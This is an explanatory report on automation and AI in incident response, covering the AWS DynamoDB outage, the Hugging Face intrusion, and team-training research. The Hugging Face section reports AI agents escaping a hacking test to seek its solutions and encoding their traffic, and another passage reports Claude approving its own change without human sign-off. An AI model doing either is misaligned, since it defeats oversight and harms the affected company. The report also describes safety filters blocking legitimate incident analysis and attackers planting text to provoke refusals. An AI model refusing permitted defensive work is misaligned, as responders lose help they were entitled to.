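Automated software restarts crashed programs, adds servers when traffic rises and moves work away from machines that seem broken (failover), but it takes no part in the responders' calls. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk that draws on his work as an incident manager, Reed points out that this software may have hidden the original fault or tried to fix it before anyone answers the page. The engineer then has to work out what the software has done as well as what went wrong. The software can also create new faults, for example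 by adding so many servers to one service that they flood another with requests.

### How two programs emptied an address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power, storage and software to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB in AWS's northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the domain name system (DNS), which programs use to look up a service's network address.

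DynamoDB sits behind a large and changing set of load balancers, machines that spread requests among servers, so AWS uses automation to keep the address records up to date. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate zones, so that one can fail without stopping the others. That night, two of them got in each other's way:

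1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started updating the addresses one by one, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took the newest and quickly applied it to every address.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check.
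4. The second Enactor had begun its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, along with every address in it.

The deletion left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. AWS calls the cause a latent defect, but it was also a coordination failure, because two programs acted on incompatible information about which plan was current. Like the fire commander with the frozen heat map, the first Enactor relied on a check that had gone out of date.

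| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | DynamoDB's address record goes blank and new connections fail |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools that the engineers need |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the system that manages physical servers |
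| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual servers start to launch again, but their network settings are delayed |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects failing health checks |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch it back on |
| 2:20 p.m. | The event ends, by AWS's reckoning |

Restoring the records took a little over two and a half hours, but AWS needed almost twelve more to deal with the consequences. Each physical server that hosts virtual ones holds a lease, a registration that a management system must keep renewing. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the management system had so many leases to restore that they timed out before it could finish, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before the restarts cleared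 the queue.

The outage also cut off people who were trying to report it. AWS's support site moved to another region, as its designers had intended, but a program that supplies account details began returning invalid answers and locked out legitimate customers. The designers had planned for that program to fail but hadn't planned for wrong answers. USS Gettysburg's identification display had failed in a similar way.

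### Health checks that removed healthy servers

AWS's Network Load Balancer runs health checks on its servers and removes those that fail from service. On the morning of 20 October, the health-check system put new virtual servers into service before their network settings had reached them. Checks could then fail even though the server and the load balancer were both sound. When that happened, the system removed the server, then put it back when the next check succeeded.

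The repeated switching gave the checking system more work, and its checks began to run late. The delays triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a whole zone, so the system was now responding partly to its own overload. The failover took still more capacity out of service, and applications that didn't have enough left elsewhere produced connection errors. At Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' programs on demand, the failed checks caused automation to shut servers down while AWS was still struggling to launch replacements.

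This was a form of friendly fire, because AWS's own automation removed working capacity that it had misclassified as faulty. A rule that treats any machine that fails its check as broken was enough to cause this, without a learned model. That rule has the same weakness as Patriot's rule about missing IFF replies, because a working machine can also fail to respond.

People broke the loop by switching off automatic failover, two and three-quarter hours after monitoring had detected the problem. AWS reports that this resolved the connection errors, although it also says the disruption to load balancers lasted until 2:09 p.m. But for the four and a half hours that failover was off, people would have had to notice any real failure in one zone and move the traffic themselves.

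AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. It gives no figure for the limit, but an invented example shows what a limit can do. An application has 100 servers and needs 60 to carry its traffic. The health checks report that 50 have failed:

| Share of requests served | The 50 servers are sound | The 50 servers are broken |
|---|---|---|
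| Failover removes all 50 | 83% | 83% |
| Failover may remove only 20 | 100% | 63% |

Without a limit, the 50 remaining servers can carry only five-sixths of the traffic. With the limit, 80 servers stay in use. If the alarm was false, they can easily carry all the traffic. If it was real, 30 of the 80 are broken, and requests sent to them fail. The limit is therefore worth having if mass alarms are more often false than real. That seems likely, because a fault in the checking system can affect every server at once, but a power cut in one zone can cause a real mass alarm, which failover is designed to handle.

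AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition between them and add protection against incorrect plans. Its engineers had to improvise a recovery procedure for the server management system that night, so AWS is building tests of how that system recovers.

### How Hugging Face found and traced an intruder

In July 2026, AI agents running OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the test's solutions, and the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem related to the test.

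A language model helped raise the alarm at Hugging Face, but the alarm took a long time to reach anyone. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses the model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security alerts, and the connection between several signals exposed the intruder. The agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a published extract from the company's later report. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the same report, adds that several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nothing raised the severity of those signs, so nobody connected them in time.

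Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. This is its own estimate, since no second team did the job by hand, but the size of the log makes it believable. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the later report's count of about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters. The responders had retrieved some of the attacking agents' logs from an outside machine they were using as a base.

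The agents had also encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords, access keys and other secrets in it, and the team recovered the rest by reproducing the agents' encoding key. A company that stopped after the simple search could have left many stolen credentials working.

Some of the evidence remained ambiguous. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for security chiefs, explains in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, that the agents had scattered test code across the systems. The responders couldn't tell it from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's access, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. They probably discarded some healthy machines, as AWS's failover had done, but they knew this might happen and judged the loss worth it.

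OpenAI's investigators did not know at first that they were working on the same incident as Hugging Face. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that its runaway agents were the intruders Hugging Face had reported four days earlier.

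### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first sent the log data to hosted models, which run on their providers' computers. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's first disclosure didn't name the models, but noze identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable, open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house.

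Providers have a good reason for such filters. If a responder pastes in a command that an attacker typed, a filter that checks only the command cannot distinguish the responder from an attacker. Adding "I am investigating an intrusion" helps very little because an attacker can write that too. Misuse is also a real danger. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, a commentary that favours wider access, reports that unauthorised people had got into restricted models and that users could sometimes bypass the safeguards on public ones. Even Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures.

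When an AI model's safety filter blocks a request during an attack, the responder can't stop to work around it. In *The safety penalty*, an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hamper live response while attackers work without such limits. According to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a post from an IT services company, some attackers now plant text in their malware to provoke refusals. If this works, they can disable a defender's AI analyst without accessing the defender's network.

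A provider can instead check who the responder is before an incident. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme offers vetted defenders less restricted versions of its models. The scheme existed before the intrusion, and access varied with the user's trust level and needs (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI opened it to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, contrasts this with Anthropic, which argued for a slower approach and tightly controlled access to its strongest model.

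OpenAI (2026) says it added Hugging Face to the scheme after the intrusion and invited other defenders to apply. Its later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), calls for giving defenders advanced AI before strong hacking tools become widely available. Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. WWT reports that both schemes allow work such as taking malware apart, and that some applicants are approved within one business day.

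A security chief quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* claims that no leading provider offers responders a verified way around the filters. These schemes do offer one, so her claim is wrong as stated, though it is fairer if she means companies that haven't already applied. Vetting within one business day is quick, but Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours once it had a model that would do the work. Verified access might not have been enough anyway, because both schemes still block requests involving command and control, the channels through which attackers direct compromised machines. Hugging Face's logs were full of traces of those channels, and it is unclear whether the block covers analysing such traces or only building new channels.

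Responders can also lose access to a hosted model for reasons unrelated to their requests. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A company using one of them to investigate an intrusion that day would have had to find another model.

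Hugging Face and SANS both advise companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. Lee writes, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." That is good advice for a company with the hardware and staff, but most companies don't specialise in AI models as Hugging Face does. Smaller firms might do better to get verified with two providers and share a local model through a security contractor. Wider access also creates risks for people other than the responders. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, wants defenders to have better access and works for a company that would benefit, yet he concedes to sceptics that the danger is real.

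### Can AI agents find the cause of an outage?

AI agents have a weaker record at working out why a service is failing than at tracing an intruder through a log. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* tested agents on faults in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The agents had to read logs and identify which component had caused each fault. Every leading model scored below 50 per cent. Developers have released stronger models since, so current scores may be higher.

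Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* tested five leading models on 1,079 diagnosis tasks. At medium difficulty, the best model found every root cause in 25.3 per cent of incidents. When the models started with only a vague report, such as users having "site issues", the best score was 10 per cent. Traversal is a vendor in this field and designed the test itself. The scoring was also strict, since an agent that found one of two causes failed the task, though it could still save the on-call engineer an hour. But reports at the start of a real outage are often vague, so the 10 per cent score may be the most relevant.

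Automated tools can also give wrong answers that look right. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test in which models read written incident reports, the models often gave a plausible but made-up cause when a report contained little detail. For a report about failed file uploads, the model correctly named the upload feature but gave the cause as a "backend service, API, or database", when the real cause was a changed setting in a load balancer. The answer still scored well because the automatic scoring gave credit for words that it shared with the correct answer. An engineer skimming such an answer during an outage could also accept it and send the database team to look for a fault that isn't there.

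Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* reports that the company's own AI assistant found the cause of one of its outages 3.5 times faster than its on-call team. The assistant investigated several types of data at once, using a separate agent for each. Grafana Labs sells the tool and chose the incident, so the result is evidence that an agent can find a cause faster than a team, but it is weak evidence of how often one will.

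Reed collected less flattering stories from other engineers. In one, a developer told Claude to ask for confirmation before changing a phrase in the software. Claude handed the job to a second agent and then approved the result itself, which led to an incident. The developer believed the system was in approval mode, but no person had approved the change. In another, an AI tool joined a team's incident chat uninvited to repeat that two colleagues were away, which everyone could already read.

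Reed also summarises a 2025 experiment that suggests how accurate such advice needs to be. Nurses did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI predictions than without them when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. If these gains and losses could simply be averaged, the AI would have to be right about 59 to 69 per cent of the time to do more good than harm. That range is only a rough guide, because the figures are second-hand, come from hospital work and describe the extremes, but the agents in the two diagnosis benchmarks scored below it.

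The nurses did better when the AI only explained the data, without recommending anything. This suggests that an agent would help more in an outage by collecting the relevant logs and recent changes than by naming a cause. The engineer would still have to identify the cause, but she would start with the evidence already gathered.

### Does automation erode the skills people need when it fails?

In a 1983 paper that Reed summarises, Bainbridge argued that more advanced automation can make the human operator more important. Machines take over the routine work, and people step in when the machines fail. But manual skills fade without use, and people can't devise a new remedy for a system they no longer understand. Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of supervisors would rely on skills they had learned by doing the job, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

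Recent evidence supports the claim that automation leaves the hard cases to people. At AWS, automation could not repair the empty address record or the jammed lease system, and engineers had no procedure for fixing the lease system. The agents in Traversal's benchmark did worst when they had the least information, which is when an experienced engineer is most useful.

None of these cases measures whether people's skills are fading. After restoring the DNS records, AWS's engineers took almost two hours to find a remedy for the lease system. That might reflect lost skill, or it might be good work on a problem nobody had seen before. To measure any loss of skill, a researcher would have to give engineers faults to diagnose without AI, then test the same people again after a year or two of working with it.

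Losing a skill also matters only if someone will need it. Reed himself mentions compilers, the programs that turn readable code into instructions for a machine. Few programmers can still write those instructions by hand, but this rarely hurts them because compilers seldom fail in a way that requires it. At Hugging Face, even people skilled at reading logs by eye could not have got through 17,600 actions in time. The team needed people who could set up another model during an incident. The old argument about losing skills is stronger for diagnosing outages, where agents still fail often, and on the unusual faults.

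Reed is particularly worried about the reviews that engineers write after an incident, which many people would like AI to write from the chat records. He objects that a summary covers only what people wrote down, and recalls incidents that happened because somebody had just come back from holiday. Engineers who no longer investigate incidents themselves also miss a chance to learn how their systems fit together, and they would need that knowledge to notice when an agent's diagnosis is wrong.

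The clearest harm in Reed's stories occurred when responders used AI to make up for a skill they lacked. During an incident, a service written in the programming language Go mishandled some data, and the person who wrote it had long since left. The responders didn't know Go, so they had an AI translate working code from an older Java version. They struggled to review the result and hadn't asked for tests. The new code caused a second incident and days of extra work. Reed thinks it made the outage two to three times longer, though he admits he can't prove it. Because the responders relied on AI, the incident commander didn't know they lacked this skill and could otherwise have looked for someone who knew Go. Reed therefore asks engineers to tell the commander whenever they use AI in an incident, and what they are using it for.

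## Does training and rehearsing together prevent these failures?

Training helps teams communicate and perform better in simulators. The experiments don't measure how often trained teams harm their own side in real emergencies, so the answer for live incidents is less certain. It also depends on what "training" means, because organisations use the word for four kinds of preparation:

| Preparation | What the warehouse responders would do | What could still go wrong |
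|---|---|---|
| Operating a console | Learn to open the drone's map and send an order | The commander doesn't know that the map can freeze |
| Learning a machine's limits | Study when the drone's model confuses people with fire | The person who spots the mistake tells nobody |
| Practising as a team | Work through simulated fires with stand-in systems, then discuss them | The real dispatch agent doesn't accept orders from the street |
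| Joint rehearsal | Run an exercise with the crews, control room and systems that would respond to a real fire | The supplier replaces the agent's model a month later |

The National Academies committee distinguishes taskwork, which covers equipment and procedures, from teamwork, which covers roles, communication and how members depend on each other. The first two kinds of preparation are mostly taskwork. Employers can test it one person and one task at a time, but those tests may not show whether someone can do the whole job. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that a trainee could meet every task standard and still be "clueless" about fighting an air battle.

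### What the US Navy tried after the Vincennes shootdown

According to Johnston and Paris, two incidents led the US Navy to start its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS). They were the Vincennes shootdown and the opposite mistake a year earlier, in 1987, when the frigate USS Stark failed to defend itself against two Iraqi missiles, which killed 37 sailors. Sperry (1995) explains in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* that the programme aimed to virtually eliminate catastrophic errors in sorting out targets in air defence.

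One part of the programme taught teams to change how they coordinate as pressure rises. Members learned to rely less on asking for information and more on offering it before being asked, which the researchers called implicit coordination. The researchers expected this to hold up better under stress because it takes fewer messages, as long as members understand the situation and each other's jobs. Members also learned to watch for signs of stress and help overloaded colleagues. In some teams, the tactical action officer, a senior decision-maker in a ship's combat information centre, also gave regular summaries of how he saw the situation. The others then needed to speak up only if they knew something different.

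Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analysed the experiment at one of its two sites, where he was also a participant. Six teams of five military students worked in a simulated combat information centre without a learned model. Two teams were controls, two received the adaptation training, and two received both the training and the summaries. Each team played a low-stress and a high-stress scenario before the training and two more scenarios afterwards.

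Green concluded that the training significantly affected the teams' performance, but he found no conclusive effect of stress. With only two teams in each group, one unusually good officer could have shifted the result. Entin and Serfaty provide better support in *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999). They report that trained teams improved significantly and also outperformed a control group, so the gain didn't come just from more practice.

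Using data from the same experiment, Sperry found that high stress made teams communicate and coordinate less well. This need not contradict Green, because coordination can get worse before a team's score falls. Sperry also found that the best teams reported higher workloads than the good ones, so a high reported workload is not a reliable sign that a team is failing.

The summaries have a drawback. In an earlier experiment that Sperry describes, teams made fewer explicit requests but more errors when their leader shared his current assessment. A wrong summary can spread the leader's mistake to everyone. If members are expected to speak up only when they disagree, the method also depends on their willingness to contradict the leader. Several people on Vincennes already believed the airliner was a fighter, and a regular summary could have reinforced that belief.

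### Letting the team review itself

Another TADMUS method, guided team self-correction, changes what happens after an exercise. Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a version of it in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*:

1. The commander briefs the team before the exercise and sets teamwork goals based on the previous review.
2. During the exercise, observers write down good and poor examples of information exchange, communication, mutual support, and leadership or initiative. They also record whether the team took the actions that each event required.
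3. The team replays the critical moments on a display that shows what was really happening, and discusses its decisions.
4. Members recall their own examples of good and poor teamwork and agree on what to change. An instructor leads the first review, and the commander leads the next.

*Guided team self-correction* (2008) reports two studies of Navy command and control teams. In the first, with 25 teams, those that used the method developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork. In the second, with 13 teams, those that used it worked together better and achieved better outcomes. The comparison teams also held reviews, but theirs went through events in chronological order and involved the members less, so the benefit came from the type of review.

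In *Effects of two types of intra-team feedback*, Rasker, Post and Schraagen distinguish performance monitoring, in which team members watch each other's work and give feedback during the task, from self-correction, in which they review their work afterwards. The strike group around USS Gettysburg needed performance monitoring in the 40 seconds between the cruiser's two missile launches, because a later review can't stop a missile in flight. Self-correction can help only if it makes people readier to speak up next time.

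The full set of TADMUS training methods would take about 12½ hours. Johnston and colleagues selected 5½ hours' worth and planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the training and a decision-support display with eight that had neither, so the design could not fully separate the effect of the training from that of the display. The researchers also had to retrain their raters and redesign a scoring form because the raters didn't agree well enough when judging teamwork.

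Conditions in the simulator were also easier than on a real ship, because the data link in Green's experiment gave every operator an ideal, uncluttered picture. The teams could practise judging an ambiguous aircraft, but not spotting a faulty display like Gettysburg's.

The Navy didn't eliminate such mistakes, but the Gettysburg case is weak evidence against TADMUS methods. The cruiser had operated with its group on only seven of the previous 45 days, so the team had little chance to use them. The Navy's 15 training initiatives since then will also be hard to judge unless it reports how much time crews spend practising together.

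### How large is the benefit?

The meta-analysis *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?* (2008) pools 93 results from studies of 2,650 teams. It finds that training has moderate benefits for what teams know, how their members feel, how they work together and how well they perform. The correlations between training and these outcomes range from about 0.35 to 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

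If 100 teams receive training, another 100 do not, and half of all 200 perform well, a correlation of 0.4 between training and performance would mean that 70 of the trained teams perform well, compared with 30 of the untrained teams. That is a large difference for a few hours or days of training. But 30 of the trained teams would still perform poorly, so an organisation shouldn't remove other safeguards because its teams have a training certificate.

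Other meta-analyses also found benefits, though they probably include many of the same studies. Delise (2010) pooled 21 studies and found gains in five kinds of outcome, including objective measures of skill. *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams* (2007) found that training improved performance by a small-to-moderate amount. It compared cross-training (in which members learn each other's jobs), self-correction training, and coordination and adaptation training, which contributed most to the improvement.

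Airlines use a related method called crew resource management, which teaches crews to use all the people, information and equipment available. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (2008) reports large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but also reports that many evaluations leave out the data needed to calculate an effect. Better cockpit behaviour should make accidents less likely, but at Überlingen the Tupolev's copilot did speak up and nobody acted on his warning.

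None of these analyses measured how often trained teams attacked their own side, and all of them predate current AI agents. The 2008 meta-analysis also found that the benefit varied with training content, team size and whether the team's membership stayed the same, so its average across 2,650 teams poorly predicts how much training would help one fire crew with a new dispatch agent.

The 2007 analysis recommends teaching teams to need less communication. This makes sense when everyone's information is correct, but the experiment with the scripted "AI" pilot suggested that it makes less sense when something fails. Instructors who praise a quiet team should check whether it was quiet because its members understood each other or because nobody had noticed the problem.

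### Practising with a machine in the team

People can swap jobs to learn what their colleagues need. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013), Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah tried this with 36 people and a robot that learned from practice. One partner placed screws and the other drilled them. In one group, the person and the robot swapped roles during virtual practice, so the robot could learn the person's preferences by watching. In the other group, the person kept the same role and rewarded or corrected the robot's choices.

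When the participants later worked with a real robot, those who had swapped roles spent 71 per cent more time working at the same time as the robot and 41 per cent less time waiting for it. But the task was repetitive, and neither partner had to deal with an emergency.

A commander could play the door controller's role in a tabletop game. An instructor would give her only the smoke readings and ask when she would close each steel door. After shutting one on a crew she couldn't see, she would probably remember that the controller has no data on where people are.

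*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2023), by Johnson, Demir and colleagues, compares two things an instructor might teach. The experiment used the simulated reconnaissance aircraft described earlier, with 30 teams of two participants and a trained experimenter posing as an AI pilot. Teams received one of three kinds of training before flying missions in which equipment and the pilot sometimes failed:

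| Training | What it emphasised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Sending information at the right time, with the "AI" setting the example | Members sent more information relative to requests, photographed targets faster and overcame more failures |
| Trust calibration | The pilot's limitations | Trust in the pilot held up better over time, but performance was no better than in the control group |
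| Control | Neither of these | The basis for comparison |

People can know that a teammate may fail without knowing what to do when it does. If an instructor has time for only one lesson, the results of this experiment support practising the exchange of information. Teaching limits could still be useful, since people in the control group had another chance to notice each failure by talking. A lone supervisor in veto mode has no colleague to ask and may depend much more on knowing when the machine tends to be wrong.

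Drawing on other research, Hawley and colleagues say that lesson should cover how reliable the system is, what causes its errors, and which situations make them more likely. Operators could then trust it in some situations and doubt it in others. The developer would first have to test the system hard enough to find those situations and be honest about the results. Even then, Hawley and colleagues aren't sure that well-prepared operators could make such distinctions in time. They also cite a finding that automation less than 75 per cent reliable is worse than no automation.

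### Does it help to disrupt the practice?

Instructors can also limit how team members interact while the team is still learning the task, which forces members to find new ways to coordinate. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) calls this perturbation training. The experiment assigned each of 26 all-human teams to this method, cross-training, or conventional practice of set procedures. Each team flew nine simulated drone missions, three of which tested its response to new situations.

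The teams that had practised with disruptions did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests, and the cross-trained teams had the highest average in the third. The teams that had practised set procedures adapted least well, yet many organisations train this way. The Army's board of inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns criticised crew training for its "rote drills".

Long experience together may not make a team more adaptable either. *Team coordination dynamics* compared how intact teams and teams whose members had changed handled unexpected obstacles, and the mixed teams adapted better. A conventional analysis didn't show the same differences in coordination, so the finding depends on a specialised mathematical method. It supports changing the line-up in some rehearsals, particularly as the usual commander may be on holiday when a real fire happens, but it doesn't justify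 sending out crews that have never met.

### A rehearsal at the warehouse

Suppose the fire service, the warehouse's owner, the control room and the machines' suppliers hold a joint rehearsal. They use artificial smoke, and each firefighter wears a radio tag that shows their position on the commander's tablet. They use the same dispatch agent as they would at a real fire, but it works on a copy of the vehicle list so it can't send away engines needed elsewhere. A safety officer with a stop button stands at every steel door, and anyone can end the exercise by saying a code word.

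The commander begins by explaining the plan and who can stop each system. Only the exercise staff know what will go wrong:

| Minute | What the staff do | What a good response looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Freeze the tag feed, so the tablet still shows the search crew in bay two after it moves to bay four | Someone notices that a radio report doesn't match the tablet and warns everyone not to rely on the tags |
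| 12 | Set up smoke so that the door controller advises closing the south doors while the dispatch agent recommends the south gate for the tanker | The commander chooses one plan and checks that the crews, the control room and both systems are following it |
| 18 | Make the agent refuse to say which stored chemicals react with water | An assistant finds the answer in a printed inventory within a minute |
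| 23 | Cut the drone's link but leave its last map on the screen | The drone operator announces the loss and the commander marks the map as old |
| 28 | Hand the hose crew's leader a card saying that a door is closing on the search crew | The leader calls a stop, and every person and system involved confirms it |

The staff also pause the exercise for 30 seconds at set moments. Without talking, each person writes down where the search crew is, what they expect to happen next and which information they doubt. Technicians save what each automated system has on record at the same moment. The TADMUS researchers similarly interrupted scenarios to ask commanders which threats came first.

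At minute eight, the answers might look like this:

| Member | Where is the search crew? | Are the tags working? |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Bay two | Yes |
| Search crew's leader | Bay four | Yes |
| Hose crew's leader | Bay four | Yes |
| Control room operator | Bay two | Yes |
| Door controller | No data on people | No connection to the tags |
| Exercise staff's record | Bay four | No |

The hose crew's leader has overheard the search crew on the radio, so she knows where it is. But she can't see the tablet and has no reason to think the commander doesn't know. If someone finds the fault at minute 11, the people running an ordinary review may praise the team for spotting it. The written answers would show that the right information was available at minute 8 but hadn't reached the commander.

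Pausing to ask about the tags can distort the exercise, because the question is a strong hint that something is wrong with them. The staff can hide the important question among several others and ask the same set in exercises where the tags work. They can also run some rehearsals without pauses and compare how long the team takes to find the fault with and without them.

Exercises should time how long each person and system takes to stop after the order is given. Suppose the hose crew stops five seconds after the leader's call and the door stops after 12, but the dispatch agent keeps sending the tanker to the closed gate for another 95 seconds because only the control room can instruct it. More practice won't remove that delay. The organisations have to give the commander a direct way to stop the agent or agree how the control room will relay her order, then repeat the last part of the exercise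 that afternoon. Hawley and colleagues recommend giving immediate feedback and repeating the parts that went badly.

### Surprises that become routine

If the tags fail at minute five in every rehearsal, crews will learn to doubt them then. Hawley and colleagues describe this danger in air-defence training. Once instructors add a past surprise to the programme, crews may treat it as one more known fault, although the next surprise may be different. Staff should therefore vary the faults and their timing. They should also run some exercises without faults, because people may otherwise learn always to overrule the machine.

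Unscripted exercises aren't much better than scripted ones. Hawley and colleagues criticize many Patriot units for letting crews play through a scenario without close supervision or useful feedback, which gave them few opportunities to learn. A good exercise surprises the players, but its designers plan each surprise to test a particular skill and have an expert watch for it.

Rehearsals are also a poor way to discover rare failures. If an agent refuses one in 20 legitimate requests, a single request in a rehearsal has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the problem. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, the team would need 59 such requests, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Engineers can send the agent thousands of test requests without firefighters present. The team should then force the refusal in a rehearsal so that people can practise what to do next.

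The dispatch agent's supplier might offer a simulated version that always refuses immediately and in plain words. The real agent might give half an answer, or take 40 seconds to refuse. Rehearsing with the real system helps, but nobody can deliberately reproduce a fault they don't know exists.

A software update can make a rehearsal out of date, so the organisers should record which version of each system they used and ask suppliers to announce changes. After an update, technicians could rerun the test requests and the stop order in an hour. The crews would need another full rehearsal only if the results changed in a way that affected them. If a supplier can alter a hosted model without notice, the fire service could run the short test every week.

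Time and effort limit how often teams can train and rehearse together. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025) argues that wargames and military exercises take so much of both that individuals get too few repetitions. It proposes shorter games about a single tactical decision. If the warehouse rehearsal occupies 20 people for six hours, it takes 120 hours of working time. A one-hour game for five people takes five hours, so the service could run 24 games in the same working time. The games would give the commander much more practice at choosing between conflicting plans. They wouldn't reveal that the agent ignores her stop order, so she needs at least one full rehearsal too.

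### Drills that organisations already run

Companies that run large computer services can often practise on the real system. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Google has run regular disaster tests since 2006. These drills avoid the problem of a simulator being more predictable than the real system, but they need strict limits because removing too much capacity causes a real outage. They also test known types of failure better than ones like the jammed lease system at AWS, for which nobody had a procedure.

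Governments have started to practise for AI incidents, mostly through tabletop exercises. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for what it described as the first federal exercise of this kind with private companies. It held a second that September and published a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents in January 2025.

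A tabletop exercise can show that two organisations don't know whom to call. That would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face spent days investigating the same intrusion without realising it. But when a participant says "we would revoke the credentials", nobody finds out whether the revocation works or how long it takes. Organisers could add a small practical test, such as phoning the emergency contact at the weekend or asking a hosted model to analyse harmless copies of attack logs.

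Air-defence crews already spend months in training, but countries and professions differ greatly in how many they require. Hawley and colleagues compared US Patriot crews with two other groups in 2006:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months, including experience in a unit |
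| US air traffic controller for aircraft between airports | 28 to 40 months |

The difference in relevant practice was even greater for the assistants, because more than half of the initial American course covered maintenance, while Israeli training for these jobs dealt only with the air battle. Israeli operators also had to pass regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty.

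The comparison doesn't show that longer training prevents mistaken launches. Hawley and colleagues give no error rates, and they don't claim that either the Israelis or the air traffic controllers train for the right length of time. Israel also chose its officer candidates from its best sergeants, so its crews might have done better even with the same training. Still, eight months is short for a job in which a crew may have only seconds to recognise that the software is wrong.

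Hawley and colleagues recommend building competence in individuals first, then crews, then larger groups of units. Joint rehearsals with other organisations belong near the end of that sequence, because someone who is still learning how to display a track's speed will get little out of an exercise about when to disbelieve the track.

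## Which designs help a team keep an accurate common picture?

Patriot operators had to open another display to check whether a supposed missile was moving as slowly as an aircraft. Training can make this check faster, but a designer could simply put the speed beside the symbol. Deciding what belongs on each screen is harder when several people and machines work together, because researchers disagree about how much of the picture a team has to share.

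### One picture, or several that fit together?

The National Academies committee uses the definitions of Mica Endsley, who devised the three levels of situation awareness. In them, a team is well informed when each member knows what his or her own job requires, and members need the same understanding only of the facts their jobs have in common. At the warehouse, the commander and both crews need to know where the search crew is, but only the hose crew needs to watch its water pressure.

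Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, argue that awareness is spread across the people and machines in a system. Each holds a different part, and the parts only have to be compatible. In their example, a firefighter carries a gas analyser that compares the air with a fixed threshold. He reads the display, realises he is in danger and pauses in a doorway. The incident commander never sees the gas reading, but she concludes from his pause that the whole crew is at risk and correctly orders everyone back to the vehicles.

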